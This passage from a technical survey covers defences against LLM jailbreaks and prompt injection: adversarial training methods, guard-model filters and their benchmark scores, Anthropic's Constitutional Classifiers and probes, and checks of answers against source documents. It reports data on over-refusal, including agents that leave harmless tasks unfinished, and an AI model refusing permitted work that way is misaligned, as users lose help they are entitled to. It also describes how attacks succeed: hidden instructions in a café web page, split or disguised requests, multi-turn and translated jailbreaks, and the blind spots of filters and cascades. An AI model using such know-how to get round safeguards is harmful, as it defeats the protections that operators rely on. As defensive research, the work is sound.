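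Fu and Wang used their result to design a variant called ER-CAT, which adds a penalty when the singular values differ widely. They measured usefulness by how often a judge preferred the model's answers to those of an older model. On Vicuna-7B, CAT reduced this share from 77% to 37%, while ER-CAT kept it at 65% with slightly weaker protection. On Llama-3.1-8B, the share was lower with ER-CAT (30%) than with CAT (46%). The gain on Vicuna may not come from the penalty at all, because ER-CAT also cut the weight of the adversarial part of the loss to a fifth of its value in CAT. Changing the strength of the penalty had no clear effect.

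### Training against injected instructions

Embedding changes were much less useful against prompt injection. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to follow the user's request and ignore instructions in the material it reads. Their baseline was trained on injections that followed fixed templates. For six other versions, they added ten adjustable embeddings to each injection, in one of three positions, and tuned the embeddings for five or ten steps. Between 2.2% and 7.0% of test injections succeeded against these versions, compared with 1.8% against the baseline. One version also lost a lot of knowledge, scoring 25.9% on MMLU-Pro, a harder relative of MMLU, while the baseline scored 46.7%.

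The baseline's 1.8% applies only to fixed test injections. Attackers who adapted to the same model succeeded in 85% to 95% of test cases. Chen, Peng and colleagues report no adaptive results for the embedding versions, so we can't tell from the experiment which approach holds up better against a determined attacker. It does show that robustness to changed embeddings may not carry over even to simple text. Ten tuning steps gave better protection than five in every position, but usually made the model less useful.

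Chen, Peng and colleagues therefore searched for text injections during training, and they also changed the loss. Take the café whose web page contains a hidden instruction to recommend it. When a visitor asks for the opening hours, the good answer y⁺ gives the hours, while the hijacked answer y⁻ recommends the café. The earlier method raised the probability of y⁺ relative to y⁻ but also kept the model close to its original version reading the same page. The original version often obeys the hidden instruction, so this held the model back. The SecPO loss uses the original version's behaviour on a clean page instead:

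L = −log S( β log [π_θ(y⁺ | x_inj) / π₀(y⁺ | x_clean)] − β log [π_θ(y⁻ | x_inj) / π₀(y⁻ | x_clean)] )

π_θ is the model in training and π₀ the original. The page with the injection is x_inj, and the same page without it is x_clean. S is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β is a fixed setting. The change matters most where an injection strongly affected the original model, because those examples now have more influence on the training.

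In the search, a second language model proposed injections, a third scored how well they worked, and the software kept the best of 240 attempts for each example. Training the 8-billion-parameter model took 18 hours on 16 H200 processors, or 288 GPU-hours. The average success rate of three adaptive attacks fell from 89.6% with the earlier method to 10.5% with the new one, while average scores on six tests of usefulness stayed at about 47%. For one of the attacks, the text search alone reduced the rate from 89.1% to 29.2%, and adding the new loss reduced it to 12.3%.

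The researchers then reused the saved injections to train a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, in 56 GPU-hours. Its average rate fell from 92.6% to 9.2%, even though nobody had searched for attacks on it. This seems to conflict with the finding by Dékány and colleagues that attacks prepared in advance lose much of their value. A plausible reason is that they prepared their attacks against an undefended model, whereas the SecPO search ran against a model that became harder to fool during training, so the saved injections include more difficult ones.

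### Covering more kinds of attack

A training set contains only a few of the ways to word a request. Hu and colleagues argue that this is why a model can resist elaborate attacks and still comply when someone translates the request or puts it in the past tense. Their method, distributional adversarial training (DAT), uses a diffusion language model, which can fill in any part of a text, not only the next token. They gave it known harmful answers and had it generate varied requests to fit them. They kept the 16 most effective of 1,000 requests per topic and applied CAT to those.

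The table shows their results for Llama-3-8B. The fourth column covers plain requests as well as four kinds of attack.

| Method | GCG success rate | Success rate of generated requests | Worst-case attack success rate | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| CAT | 4% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| LAT | 9% | 94% | 94% | 44.4% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 92% | 94% | 67.2% |
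| MixAT with some GCG | 4% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |

DAT has by far the lowest worst-case rate, but nearly all of its advantage comes from the generated requests, and DAT was trained on data from the same kind of generator. It did slightly worse than CAT against GCG. Worst-case rates also depend heavily on which attacks are included. On the same base model, MixAT with GCG had a worst-case rate of 15% in Dékány's tests and 77% here, almost entirely because Hu and colleagues added one new attack.

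Hu and colleagues also proved that the model's risk in use differs from its risk in training by at most 2Md, where M is the largest possible loss and d measures how far the generated requests differ from real ones. This bound is useful only if the generated requests resemble real ones, and nobody can measure d directly. More direct evidence comes from a separate run, in which increasing the number of generated requests per topic from 1 to 16 reduced the success rate of such requests from 54% to 22%.

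*Target-Free Latent Safety Alignment* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is less favourable to DAT. It tested several methods against seven kinds of attack, including translated requests, and scored the harmfulness of the replies out of 100. On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, replies to translated requests scored 15.8 without a defence, 6.4 with LAT and 6.0 with DAT. If the problem was poor coverage of language, the diffusion model seems to have done little to solve it, at least for translation.

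Chen, Wang and colleagues see a different gap. LAT usually pushes the model's activations towards one fixed harmful answer, so the model practises against only one kind of failure. Their method learns a whole set of changes, v₁ to v_K, without any target answer. It adds each change to an early layer and records the average shift, c₁ to c_K, in a later layer. It then chooses the changes that maximise the nuclear norm of the matrix C = [c₁, …, c_K], which is the sum of its singular values and has an upper limit:

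‖C‖∗ ≤ ‖c₁‖ + … + ‖c_K‖

The two sides are equal only if all the shifts are at right angles. Two shifts of length 1 in the same direction give a nuclear norm of about 1.4, while two at right angles give 2. Maximising the nuclear norm therefore favours shifts that are both strong and different. In practice, different changes made the model fail in recognisably different ways, such as playing a role, writing code or switching language. The developer then trains the model to refuse harmful requests under all of these changes and to answer harmless ones as before.

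On Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average score over the seven attacks was 29.4 without a defence, 10.2 with LAT, 8.7 with DAT and 4.1 with the new method. The improvement was largest for requests disguised as programming tasks, where LAT had barely helped. The diversity of the changes appears to matter more than their number, because training on the 64 most dissimilar changes worked as well as training on all 512. False refusals on OR-Bench, another collection of harmless requests that look harmful, rose from 5.6% without a defence to 12.5% with the new method and 21.5% with LAT. The researchers had trained on 1,000 other requests from the same collection, which may explain part of the new method's advantage over LAT.

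WARDEN, a method by Zhang and colleagues, keeps the attacks unchanged but gives more weight to training examples with a high loss, on which the model is still vulnerable. The weights are a softmax of the losses, with a parameter τ as the temperature.

If three examples have losses of 1, 1 and 4, plain averaging gives each a weight of one third. The example with the highest loss gets 40% of the weight when τ = 10 and 91% when τ = 1. The formula follows from minimising the worst average loss over all weightings within a set distance of equal weights. In the most effective version, the software recalculates τ for every batch of examples.

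WARDEN helped most where the original method left many weaknesses. On Mistral-7B it reduced CAPO's average attack success rate from 44% to 21%, while the share of simple harmless questions the model answered fell from 97.5% to 95%. On Zephyr-7B the attack success rate fell from 23% to 12%, but the share of harmless questions answered fell from 97.5% to 47.5%, so the better protection may come almost entirely from the model refusing more often. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that giving more weight to difficult training examples does not guarantee protection against attacks that differ substantially from them.

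### Noticing when the training falls short

A team can detect poor coverage by keeping whole families of attack out of training and comparing results. Testing with new examples of a familiar attack isn't enough. Tests using only GCG would have shown a success rate of zero against R2D2, but paraphrases succeeded 65% of the time. For this reason, Chen, Peng and colleagues trained on one search method and tested with three others. Attacks tuned to the finished model need separate tests. The attacks that still succeed can also show what the training lacked. For example, many of the injections that got past SecPO were framed as a necessary step in the user's task.

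Late in SecPO training, the search rarely found an injection that worked. The model may have become robust, or the search may be too weak to find the injections that still work. Running a longer or different search against the same version of the model helps show which is true.

False refusals are easy to miss with the wrong test. After MixAT training, Qwen2.5-32B scored 80.7% on MMLU, almost the same as before, and still answered 90% of the simple harmless questions. But on XSTest it answered only 47.2%, down from 98.8%. A developer needs to test with harmless requests that sound dangerous. For example, the tourist office could ask where to shoot the footbridge at sunset, as a visitor with a camera might. False refusals can also cause agents to leave harmless tasks unfinished. Chen, Peng and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.0 completed 70% of the harmless tasks in one test of agents,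 against 83% for GPT-5.5, and attributed much of the shortfall to excessive refusals.

Some training methods let a developer adjust the balance between protection and usefulness after training. LoRA stores what the model has learned as a separate addition to the weights, and Dékány and colleagues multiplied this addition by different factors. Factors between 0.5 and 1 kept most of MixAT's protection with little loss of usefulness, while factors above 1 led to many more refusals.

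Training a small model with embedding changes costs about $10, while training with a thorough text search can take hundreds of GPU-hours. The more expensive a method is, the more tempting it is to skip it when a new version of the model comes out. A team can check whether old training data still suffices by rerunning the search for attacks on the new version. If the search succeeds more often than it did against the previous version, the model needs new training. Shortcuts can reduce the cost, but they need the same check. A method by He and colleagues cut the computation per step by 29.6% on average, partly by searching for attacks on a slimmed-down copy of the model, but it also lost some robustness.

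No version of this training teaches the model to express doubt. The loss rewards refusals of harmful requests and normal answers to everything else, and many versions keep the normal answers close to those of the original model, including the wrong ones. Developers can train a model to express uncertainty, but that requires different examples and a different loss. Chen, Peng and colleagues state that their defence does not specifically address existing errors such as hallucinations. When tested on the tourist office's factual questions, the assistant would probably still date the footbridge to 1931, as confidently as before.

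After adversarial training, a model may refuse more factual questions without singling out those it would answer incorrectly. To check for this, the team can sort the questions by whether the original model answered them correctly. If the trained model declines both groups equally often, its refusals are unrelated to whether the original model had the right answer.

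## Filtering harmful requests and answers

Some jailbreaks still work after adversarial training, so developers often add filters that check a model's inputs and outputs for harmful content. Checking whether an answer has factual support requires other methods. Developers can update a filter without retraining the model it protects. The best filters now catch more than nine in ten plainly worded harmful requests in a fraction of a second, but they do worse when an attacker disguises the request. Because harmful requests are rare, even a very accurate filter can block more legitimate users than attackers.

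### What to inspect

A filter can check the user's request, the model's answer or the whole exchange. Checking the request saves time and computation, because a blocked request never reaches the model. In *SoK: Evaluating Jailbreak Guardrails for Large Language Models*, Wang, Ji and colleagues (2025) placed the same filters before and after a model. Each filter added more delay when placed after the model, because it had to wait for the answer.

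An answer is often easier to judge than a request, as with the rude verse disguised as a song in a comic play. But some answers look harmless without the request. For example, a visitor might tell the tourist office's assistant that "the old goat" means the mayor, then ask for a rude verse about the goat. A filter that checks only the answer receives what looks like a poem about an animal. An exchange classifier checks the request and answer together, so it can flag the verse. Some filters cover the whole conversation, since a person can also build up a request over several messages.

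### What to inspect it with

The simplest filters use rules, such as a list of forbidden words. Rules are fast and easy to understand, but they miss anything their author did not anticipate, such as a swear word with full stops between its letters. Simple statistical tests have similar gaps. Wang and colleagues tried a perplexity filter, which blocks text that a language model rates as very improbable. It stopped 38% of GCG attacks, whose added tokens look like gibberish, but none of the eight other kinds of attack.

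Guard models are language models fine-tuned to label text as safe or harmful. Their training sets have grown quickly. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for judging the safety of reasoning models, Meta trained the first Llama Guard in 2023 on about 14,000 examples, while Alibaba used 1.19 million for Qwen3Guard in 2025. Most guard models have a fixed list of harm categories. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard also accepts custom categories, which would suit the tourist office, because a standard list may not cover gentle mockery of local officials.

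A developer can instead prompt a general-purpose model to decide whether a text is harmful. This needs no training, and the developer can change the policy by editing the prompt. But the model is usually larger than a guard model and takes longer to answer.

A probe is a small classifier that uses the protected model's activations instead of its text. The model computes these activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Using a probe requires access to the model's internals, so the company running the model could add one, but the tourist office couldn't because it only reaches the model over the internet.

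### What happens after a flag

Systems usually respond to a flag by blocking the request or replacing the answer with a refusal. Replacing an answer is harder when the system shows it word by word, because the user may already have read part of it. The filter then has to score the text as it appears and stop the answer as soon as the score is too high. The software around the filter can also fail. During one test of Anthropic's classifiers, a programming error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after a flag.

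A system can also pass a flagged exchange to a more accurate filter or a person. *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026) describes a less restrictive option in which the guard gives the model a short safety note and lets it answer. In its experiments, this reduced unnecessary refusals and improved robustness. But the response still depends on the model, which a jailbreak may already have manipulated.

### How current guard models compare

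Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 filters in *BELLS-O*, the broadest independent comparison. Their main test used 1,100 clearly harmful and 300 clearly harmless requests, and a similar set of answers. The table shows some of the results. The last two rows are general-purpose models instructed to look for harm.

| Filter | Harmful requests detected | Harmless requests flagged | Harmful answers detected | Seconds per request |
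|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B (strict) | 94.9% | 0.0% | 95.8% | 0.19 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 93.1% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.19 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 92.9% | 0.3% | 94.3% | 0.17 |
| WildGuard | 92.5% | 0.3% | 91.3% | 0.17 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 89.0% | 0.0% | 90.2% | 0.51 |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 70.4% | 2.0% | 82.3% | 0.29 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 18.3% | 0.0% | 18.0% | 0.03 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 93.5% | 0.3% | 94.6% | 0.72 |
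| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% | 0.0% | 92.1% | 0.68 |

The best guard models detected about as much harmful content as the best general-purpose models and were several times faster. Cost depended more on how the developer ran the filter than on its type. Qwen3Guard cost about 13 cents per 1,000 requests when it processed them one at a time, but less than half a cent when it processed them in batches.

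The false refusal rates are imprecise. A filter that flags none of 300 harmless requests could still have a true rate of up to 1.3%. The rates also depend on which harmless requests are used. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) found a rate of 0.1% for Llama Guard 4 on a different set, compared with 2.0% in the table.

Jailbreaks change the ranking. Waibl and colleagues wrapped both harmful and harmless requests in known jailbreak techniques and tested filters designed to detect them. Lakera Guard, a commercial product, caught 95.3% of the harmful requests but also flagged 81.9% of the harmless ones. It apparently responded to the wrapping more than to the request inside. The general-purpose model GPT-5.2 had a better balance, with 90.5% detected and 15.9% wrongly flagged. For prompt injection, a small specialised filter called PIGuard did far better than any general-purpose model, detecting 92.1% of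 injections against at most 69.2%, with a false refusal rate of 0.3%. (The general-purpose models had instructions to look for harm, not for injections, which put them at a disadvantage.)

The guard models in the table were not part of the jailbreak test, but Wang and colleagues tested WildGuard and some older models against nine kinds of attack on Llama-3-8B. One attack, which unfolds over several messages and adapts to the model's replies, succeeded more than 90% of the time against nearly every filter. The other eight succeeded 15.2% of the time on average without a filter. The original Llama Guard, checking requests, only reduced this to 14.2%, while WildGuard reduced it to 4.1%. GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, reduced it to 3.7% but was among the slowest filters.

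Newer guards are designed to provide the benefit of reasoning without the delay. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a guard that reasons in its activations instead of text. The guard missed 3.3% of harmful prompts in WildJailbreak, a large collection of jailbreaks, and flagged 9.05% of the harmless ones. It also flagged 4% of the harmless requests in XSTest.

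Good benchmark results may not carry over to new prompts. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten open guard models on 1,300 published prompts and 145 new ones. Qwen3Guard's accuracy fell from 91.0% on the published prompts to 33.8% on the new ones, WildGuard's from 87.1% to 41.5%, and Granite Guardian 3.3's from 84.8% to 46.9%. Young suggests that the models may have been trained on the published prompts.

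That is possible, but Qwen3Guard also did well on *BELLS-O*, which includes many prompts written for that benchmark. Indirect wording seems a better explanation. Waibl and colleagues used only clear cases, whereas many of Young's new prompts were worded as ordinary business or research requests. An honest employee could reasonably ask some of them, so whether a filter should block them is debatable.

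Young also found that, in 11% to 14% of their responses, two of the guard models answered a harmful request instead of labelling it. A developer can protect against this by accepting only the expected labels from the filter and never showing its raw output to users.

### Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers

Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, has published unusually detailed accounts of its filters. The filters focus on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and are designed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a domain. These jailbreaks are more dangerous than a prompt that obtains a single answer, because a person trying to make a weapon would need answers to many questions.

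*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version. It starts with a "constitution", a plain-language list of harmful kinds of content and harmless ones, such as school chemistry. A language model without safety training writes requests and answers for every item on the list. The developers then translate and paraphrase these examples, disguise some with known jailbreak techniques, and use them to train two classifiers. One checks the request, and the other scores the answer after every token. To cover a new danger, the developers change the list and generate new examples.

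The answer classifier has to judge an unfinished text, although its training labels describe the finished one. Its score at token t is

pₜ = (1 − ω) σ(zₜ) + ω max_{s ≤ t} σ(zₛ)

where zₜ is the classifier's raw score, σ turns it into a probability, and ω rises from 0 to 1 during training. At first the classifier learns from every position separately. Later, the highest score so far counts, because in use a single high score stops the answer for good.

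The developers tested the classifiers on thousands of automated jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using techniques left out of the training data. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the classifiers reduced the attack success rate from 86% to 4.4%. They also increased compute use by 23.7% and refusals by 0.38 percentage points, the latter measured in a sample of 5,000 real conversations.

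The large human test described by Sharma and colleagues used a different system, an early prototype. Anthropic invited 405 people to attack it and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying, but nobody obtained answers to all ten target questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. However, the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for use in a product. Anthropic's later summary also reports that someone found a universal jailbreak during a bug bounty programme.

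On a random sample of prompts from the human test, the attack success rate was 14% for the model alone, 2% with the request classifier and 0.5% with both classifiers. The 14% is far below the 86% in the automated test, probably because many participants had reworded the questions so much that the answers were no longer very harmful.

### Checking the whole exchange

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Attackers could split a harmful request into pieces that looked harmless separately, or have the model disguise its answer so that it made little sense without the request. Such tricks also make the model less capable. Two of them reduced Claude Opus 4's accuracy on a set of difficult science questions from 74% to 49% and 32%. But the size of the loss varied, so an attacker may find a disguise that weakens the model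 less.

The new version therefore uses an exchange classifier, which checks the request, then checks it again together with the answer as the model generates it. This increased the compute needed for filtering by 50%. To reduce this, the developers first built a cascade, in which a small classifier screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier. They then replaced the small classifier with a probe.

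### Training the probe

The probe takes the activations from all layers of the model at each token, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds them up:

zₜ = W · hₜ + b

Here hₜ is the list of activations at token t, and W and b are the parameters the probe learns. A high zₜ suggests harm. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token for an open model with 27 billion parameters. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

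Single tokens can produce misleading spikes, so training averages the scores of 16 consecutive tokens:

z̄ₜ = (zₜ + zₜ₋₁ + … + zₜ₋₁₅) / 16

If one token scores 15 and the other 15 tokens score −5, the average is −3.75, which still indicates harmless text. In use, the system replaces this average with a running one that gives recent tokens more weight, because then it only has to store one number.

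The loss function deals with the problem of unfinished text. Suppose two poems open with the same lines about the town. One goes on to insult the mayor and the other does not. The training labels call the first poem harmful and the second harmless, although their opening lines are identical. An ordinary loss would teach the probe to give those lines a 50% probability of harm. The new loss gives each position a weight:

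wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ / τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ / τ)

L = Σₜ wₜ · BCE(y, σ(z̄ₜ))

The label y is 1 for a harmful exchange and 0 for a harmless one. Binary cross-entropy (BCE) is −log p for a harmful exchange and −log(1 − p) for a harmless one, where p is the predicted probability of harm. The temperature τ was 1.

If a harmful poem has averaged scores of −4, −4 and 3 at three positions, equal weights would give a loss of about 2.7, mostly from the two harmless opening positions. With the new weights, the last position counts for 99.8% and the loss is only 0.06, so the probe can rate the opening as harmless with almost no penalty. If a harmless poem had the same scores, the last position would still get nearly all the weight, and the loss would be about 3. This high loss strongly discourages false alarms, which matters because a single one stops the whole answer.

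On about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human tests, the probe did almost as well as a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model. Averaging and weighting each helped, and using both helped most. Using all layers worked better than using only some and gave an attack success rate of about 1.4%.

In the final system, the probe checks every exchange. If its score passes a threshold, the system also runs the Haiku classifier and combines the two scores:

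z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

For example, if the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the final score is 1.1 − 1.35 = −0.25. This is below a threshold of zero, so the answer would continue. The combination worked better than either part alone, apparently because the errors of the probe and the classifier overlap less than those of two text classifiers.

### What a cascade costs

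If the first stage costs c₁ per exchange, the second costs c₂, and the system escalates a share e of the traffic, the average cost is:

cost = c₁ + e · c₂

In the earlier cascade, the small classifier used about a third as much compute as the large one and escalated about 10% of traffic. If the large classifier's compute per request, c₂, is set to 1, the cascade uses 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, or 43% of the compute needed to run the large classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of that (0.33 / 0.43), so escalating less would save little. Even a 1% escalation rate would only reduce the total to 0.34.

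A first stage that needs less computation reduces the total much further. With the probe, c₁ is close to zero and the system escalated about 5.5% of traffic, so the total computation is about 0.055, roughly an eighth of 0.43. This agrees with the eightfold reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. Anthropic puts the remaining overhead at about 1% of the computation needed to run the model.

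A drawback of a cascade is that the second stage never checks exchanges that the first stage lets through. If the first stage misses 3% of attacks, the whole system can catch at most 97%. For the earlier cascade, the developers set the first threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from their own tests. This also flagged many harmless exchanges, but the second stage could clear them before anyone noticed.

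### How much more robust the new version is

Anthropic paid people to attack each system and try to get answers to eight target questions. Cunningham and colleagues counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it produced answers to more than five of the questions, with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers. The costs in the table are relative to the older system, which the researchers rebuilt for the comparison.

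| System | Filtering cost | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attempts | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 attempts | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older system | 100% | 13 | 695,000 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 | 226,000 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 5 | 569,000 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe and classifier | 3.5% | 1 | 198,000 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The final system has the lowest vulnerability rate, but the evidence is weak because it had only one vulnerability in 198,000 attempts. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.0001 to 0.028 per thousand, which includes the older system's rate of 0.019. If the two systems were equally vulnerable, the new one would still do this well about 15% of the time. The three newer systems together had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 attempts, or 0.008 per thousand. This is better evidence that checking the whole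 exchange helps, although the questions and rewards changed between tests, and attempts by the same person are not independent.

The rate also depends on who is attacking. In the bounty programme, no participant found a universal jailbreak that made the two-stage cascade give answers as detailed as an unprotected model's. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. Anthropic reported in January 2026 that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours of attacks. Attackers who adapt to a filter over a longer period may do better.

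The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic reports an 87% reduction by comparing the final system's 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025. Compared with the rebuilt older system, which refused 0.073% of real traffic, the reduction is about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the two-stage cascade.

### Why most flags can be wrong

Small false refusal rates matter because harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 100 out of one million exchanges are harmful. This figure is hypothetical, since the true share varies between services and is hard to measure. Suppose also that the filter catches 95% of the harmful exchanges, or 95 of them. The share of flags that are correct is:

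precision = correct flags / (correct flags + false flags)

The table uses the published refusal rates as false refusal rates. Rates measured on all traffic include any correct refusals, so they slightly overstate false refusals.

| False refusal rate | Legitimate exchanges blocked | Harmful exchanges caught | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 95 | 2.4% |
| 0.073% | about 730 | 95 | 11.5% |
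| 0.05% | about 500 | 95 | 16% |

Even at a false-positive rate of 0.05%, the filter blocks about five legitimate exchanges for every harmful one. The rate would have to fall below 0.01% for half of the flags to be correct. Catching all 100 harmful exchanges instead of 95 would hardly help, because the false alarms come from the 999,900 legitimate ones.

This affects what a developer should do after a filter flags an exchange. Declining to answer one question only slightly inconveniences a legitimate user, and it may be practical for a person to review 600 exchanges. Automatically closing every flagged account would mostly punish people who had done nothing wrong.

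False alarms also affect some users more than others. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for questions about chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the text classifiers did. A chemistry student may therefore be refused far more often than average.

### What filters miss

An exchange classifier evaluates an answer together with its request, but it can't connect pieces of information that an attacker collects in separate conversations or from different services. Each piece may be an ordinary fact that the filter should allow. In the first human test of Constitutional Classifiers, the most successful participants mostly asked innocent-sounding versions of the questions or obtained very long answers that happened to contain some of the required details.

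Filters are also weaker outside the subjects and languages of their training data. Constitutional Classifiers for weapons would not block the verse on the mayor. Wang and colleagues tested several request filters on 315 harmful requests in Bengali. The original Llama Guard labelled 95% of them safe, WildGuard 80% and GuardReasoner 35%. A tourist office with visitors from many countries should test its filter in their languages, even if the English results are excellent.

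Other requests are ambiguous in any language. Someone who asks the assistant where the mayor goes walking on Sundays may want to say hello, or may be a stalker. Qwen3Guard labels uncertain cases "controversial", and the developer decides whether to block them. In *RealGuard* (2026), blocking controversial requests raised the share of harmful requests detected by the 4-billion-parameter version from 78.3% to 94.6%, but overall accuracy fell from 91.3% to 85.7% because the filter also blocked more harmless requests. A more accurate classifier may not help with the question about the mayor's walks, because the wording is the same whatever the person intends. The tourist office could instead forbid the assistant to give out the movements of officials or private people.

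## Checking answers against their sources

The sentence "The footbridge opened in 1931" would not trigger a harmful-content filter even if the year were wrong, because its tone is polite and its subject is harmless. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) notes that toxicity classifiers miss misinformation in neutral, professional language. To catch this kind of error, a system has to compare the answer with a source document.

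LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* defines grounded factuality as a statement being supported by evidence documents. A model can still make unsupported statements when it is given the documents. Hobbs and Hinson (2026), in *GauntletScore*, cite a leaderboard from Vectara that tests how faithfully models summarise a given text. In October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%, compared with 5.6% for GPT-4.1, from April 2025, so newer models aren't reliably better at this.

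### Four claims about a footbridge

Suppose a visitor asks about the old footbridge, and the assistant drafts this answer: "It is 40 metres long and has an oak deck. It opened in 1931, and cyclists have to push their bikes across." The tourist office's leaflet gives the same length and deck material. It also includes a rule that cyclists must dismount on all the town's bridges, but it contains no date.

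The system first splits the draft into claims, usually with a language model. Claimify, introduced in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025), does this in three stages. It drops text that nobody could verify, such as "well worth a visit", works out what words like "it" refer to, and then breaks each sentence into claims that make sense alone. Some earlier methods skipped the second stage. *VERISCORE* (2024) gives the example "His notable film credits include The Game", which is impossible to check without knowing who "his" refers to.

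Next, the system looks for passages that might support each claim. The leaflet is short, but many checkers have to cut a long document into chunks. A judge then estimates whether each passage entails the claim, which means that the claim must be true if the passage is. The claim's score is the highest one that any passage gives it:

score(c) = maxₖ P(passage k entails c)

With a threshold of 0.5, the result might look like this (the scores are invented):

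| Claim | Closest passage in the leaflet | Score | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The old footbridge is 40 metres long | Length of the footbridge | 0.98 | Keep |
| The old footbridge has an oak deck | Description of the deck | 0.97 | Keep |
| The old footbridge opened in 1931 | None with a date | 0.03 | Remove |
| Cyclists have to push their bikes across the old footbridge | Rule about dismounting on the town's bridges | 0.85 | Keep |

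The last claim scores a little lower because its wording differs from the leaflet's and the judge has to infer that the rule covers this bridge.

If the leaflet had dated the opening to 1932, it would contradict the claim, and the system could correct the year instead of removing it. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) defines a contradicting sentence as one whose negation follows from the document. A fabricated sentence neither contradicts the document nor follows from it, even with general knowledge. Some sentences fall between supported and fabricated. If the leaflet states that the museum closes on public holidays, an answer that it closes on Christmas Day relies on knowledge outside the leaflet. The developer has to decide whether the judge may use such knowledge.

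Splitting an answer into claims is fairly reliable but misses some details. In Metropolitansky and Larson's tests, 99% of Claimify's claims followed from the original text, but the claims covered only 87.6% of the text's verifiable details. Claimify also drops a whole sentence if it can't resolve an ambiguity in it. A guardrail should treat such sentences as unchecked, not as correct.

Splitting claims into smaller parts doesn't always make checking more accurate. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, studied claims posted on Twitter during breaking news. Splitting them clearly improved the verdicts only when each part came with its own evidence. Repeating all the evidence for every part didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. But *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found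 that unsplit claims sometimes passed when the evidence supported only part of them.

Judging claims one by one also limits the damage from false alarms. Hobbs and Hinson's checker keeps about 82% of supported claims. If its errors were independent, a correct answer with four claims would pass intact only 45% of the time (0.82⁴), so a system that rejected the whole answer whenever any claim failed would discard more than half of such answers.

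The system can also ask the model to revise a claim instead of deleting it. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, had models explain Formula 1 race strategy, checked the explanations against race data, and sent back a list of contradicted claims and missing facts. For GPT-5.4 mini, this raised the share of claims supported by the data from 64% to 88%. If the visitor asked only for the opening date, neither revision nor deletion helps because the leaflet doesn't contain it, so the system needs a fallback.

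### Accuracy, cost and delay

Several kinds of model can act as the judge. Entailment models are small networks that label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neither. They can be crude. Giri and colleagues found that a widely used one, bart-large-mnli, rated merely unrelated text as a near-certain contradiction. Dedicated checkers such as MiniCheck are also fairly small, but they learn from examples of supported and unsupported claims. A large general-purpose model needs only an instruction to do the check. In 2026, several companies released decision models, which give a probability for each answer in a fixed list and choose one, without writing any text.

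The LLM-AggreFact benchmark tests judges on 29,320 claims from 11 datasets. Its metric is balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of supported and unsupported claims judged correctly, so guessing gives 50%. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports 77.4% for MiniCheck-7B and 77.2% for the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By November 2026, the best single model, nimble-v4-max, had reached 79.45%. GauntletScore, a product sold by Hobbs and Hinson that combines three models, scored 79.51%, but its lead of 0.06 points is tiny compared with its confidence interval of about two points. All the leading systems score only about 60% on one dataset, ExpertQA.

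Detectors with equal scores can make very different errors. In *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested five decision models and GPT-6 Sol, a large general-purpose model. The table shows results for three of them on 2,675 answers from RAGTruth, a collection of answers that models wrote from source documents.

| Judge | Balanced accuracy | Hallucinations missed | Sound answers flagged | Cost per 1,000 answers | Delay |
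|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity Decider | 82.7% | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.03 | 0.34 s |
| Jev | 82.5% | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.08 | 0.28 s |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82.7% | 5.9% | 28.8% | $4.10 | 2.0 s |

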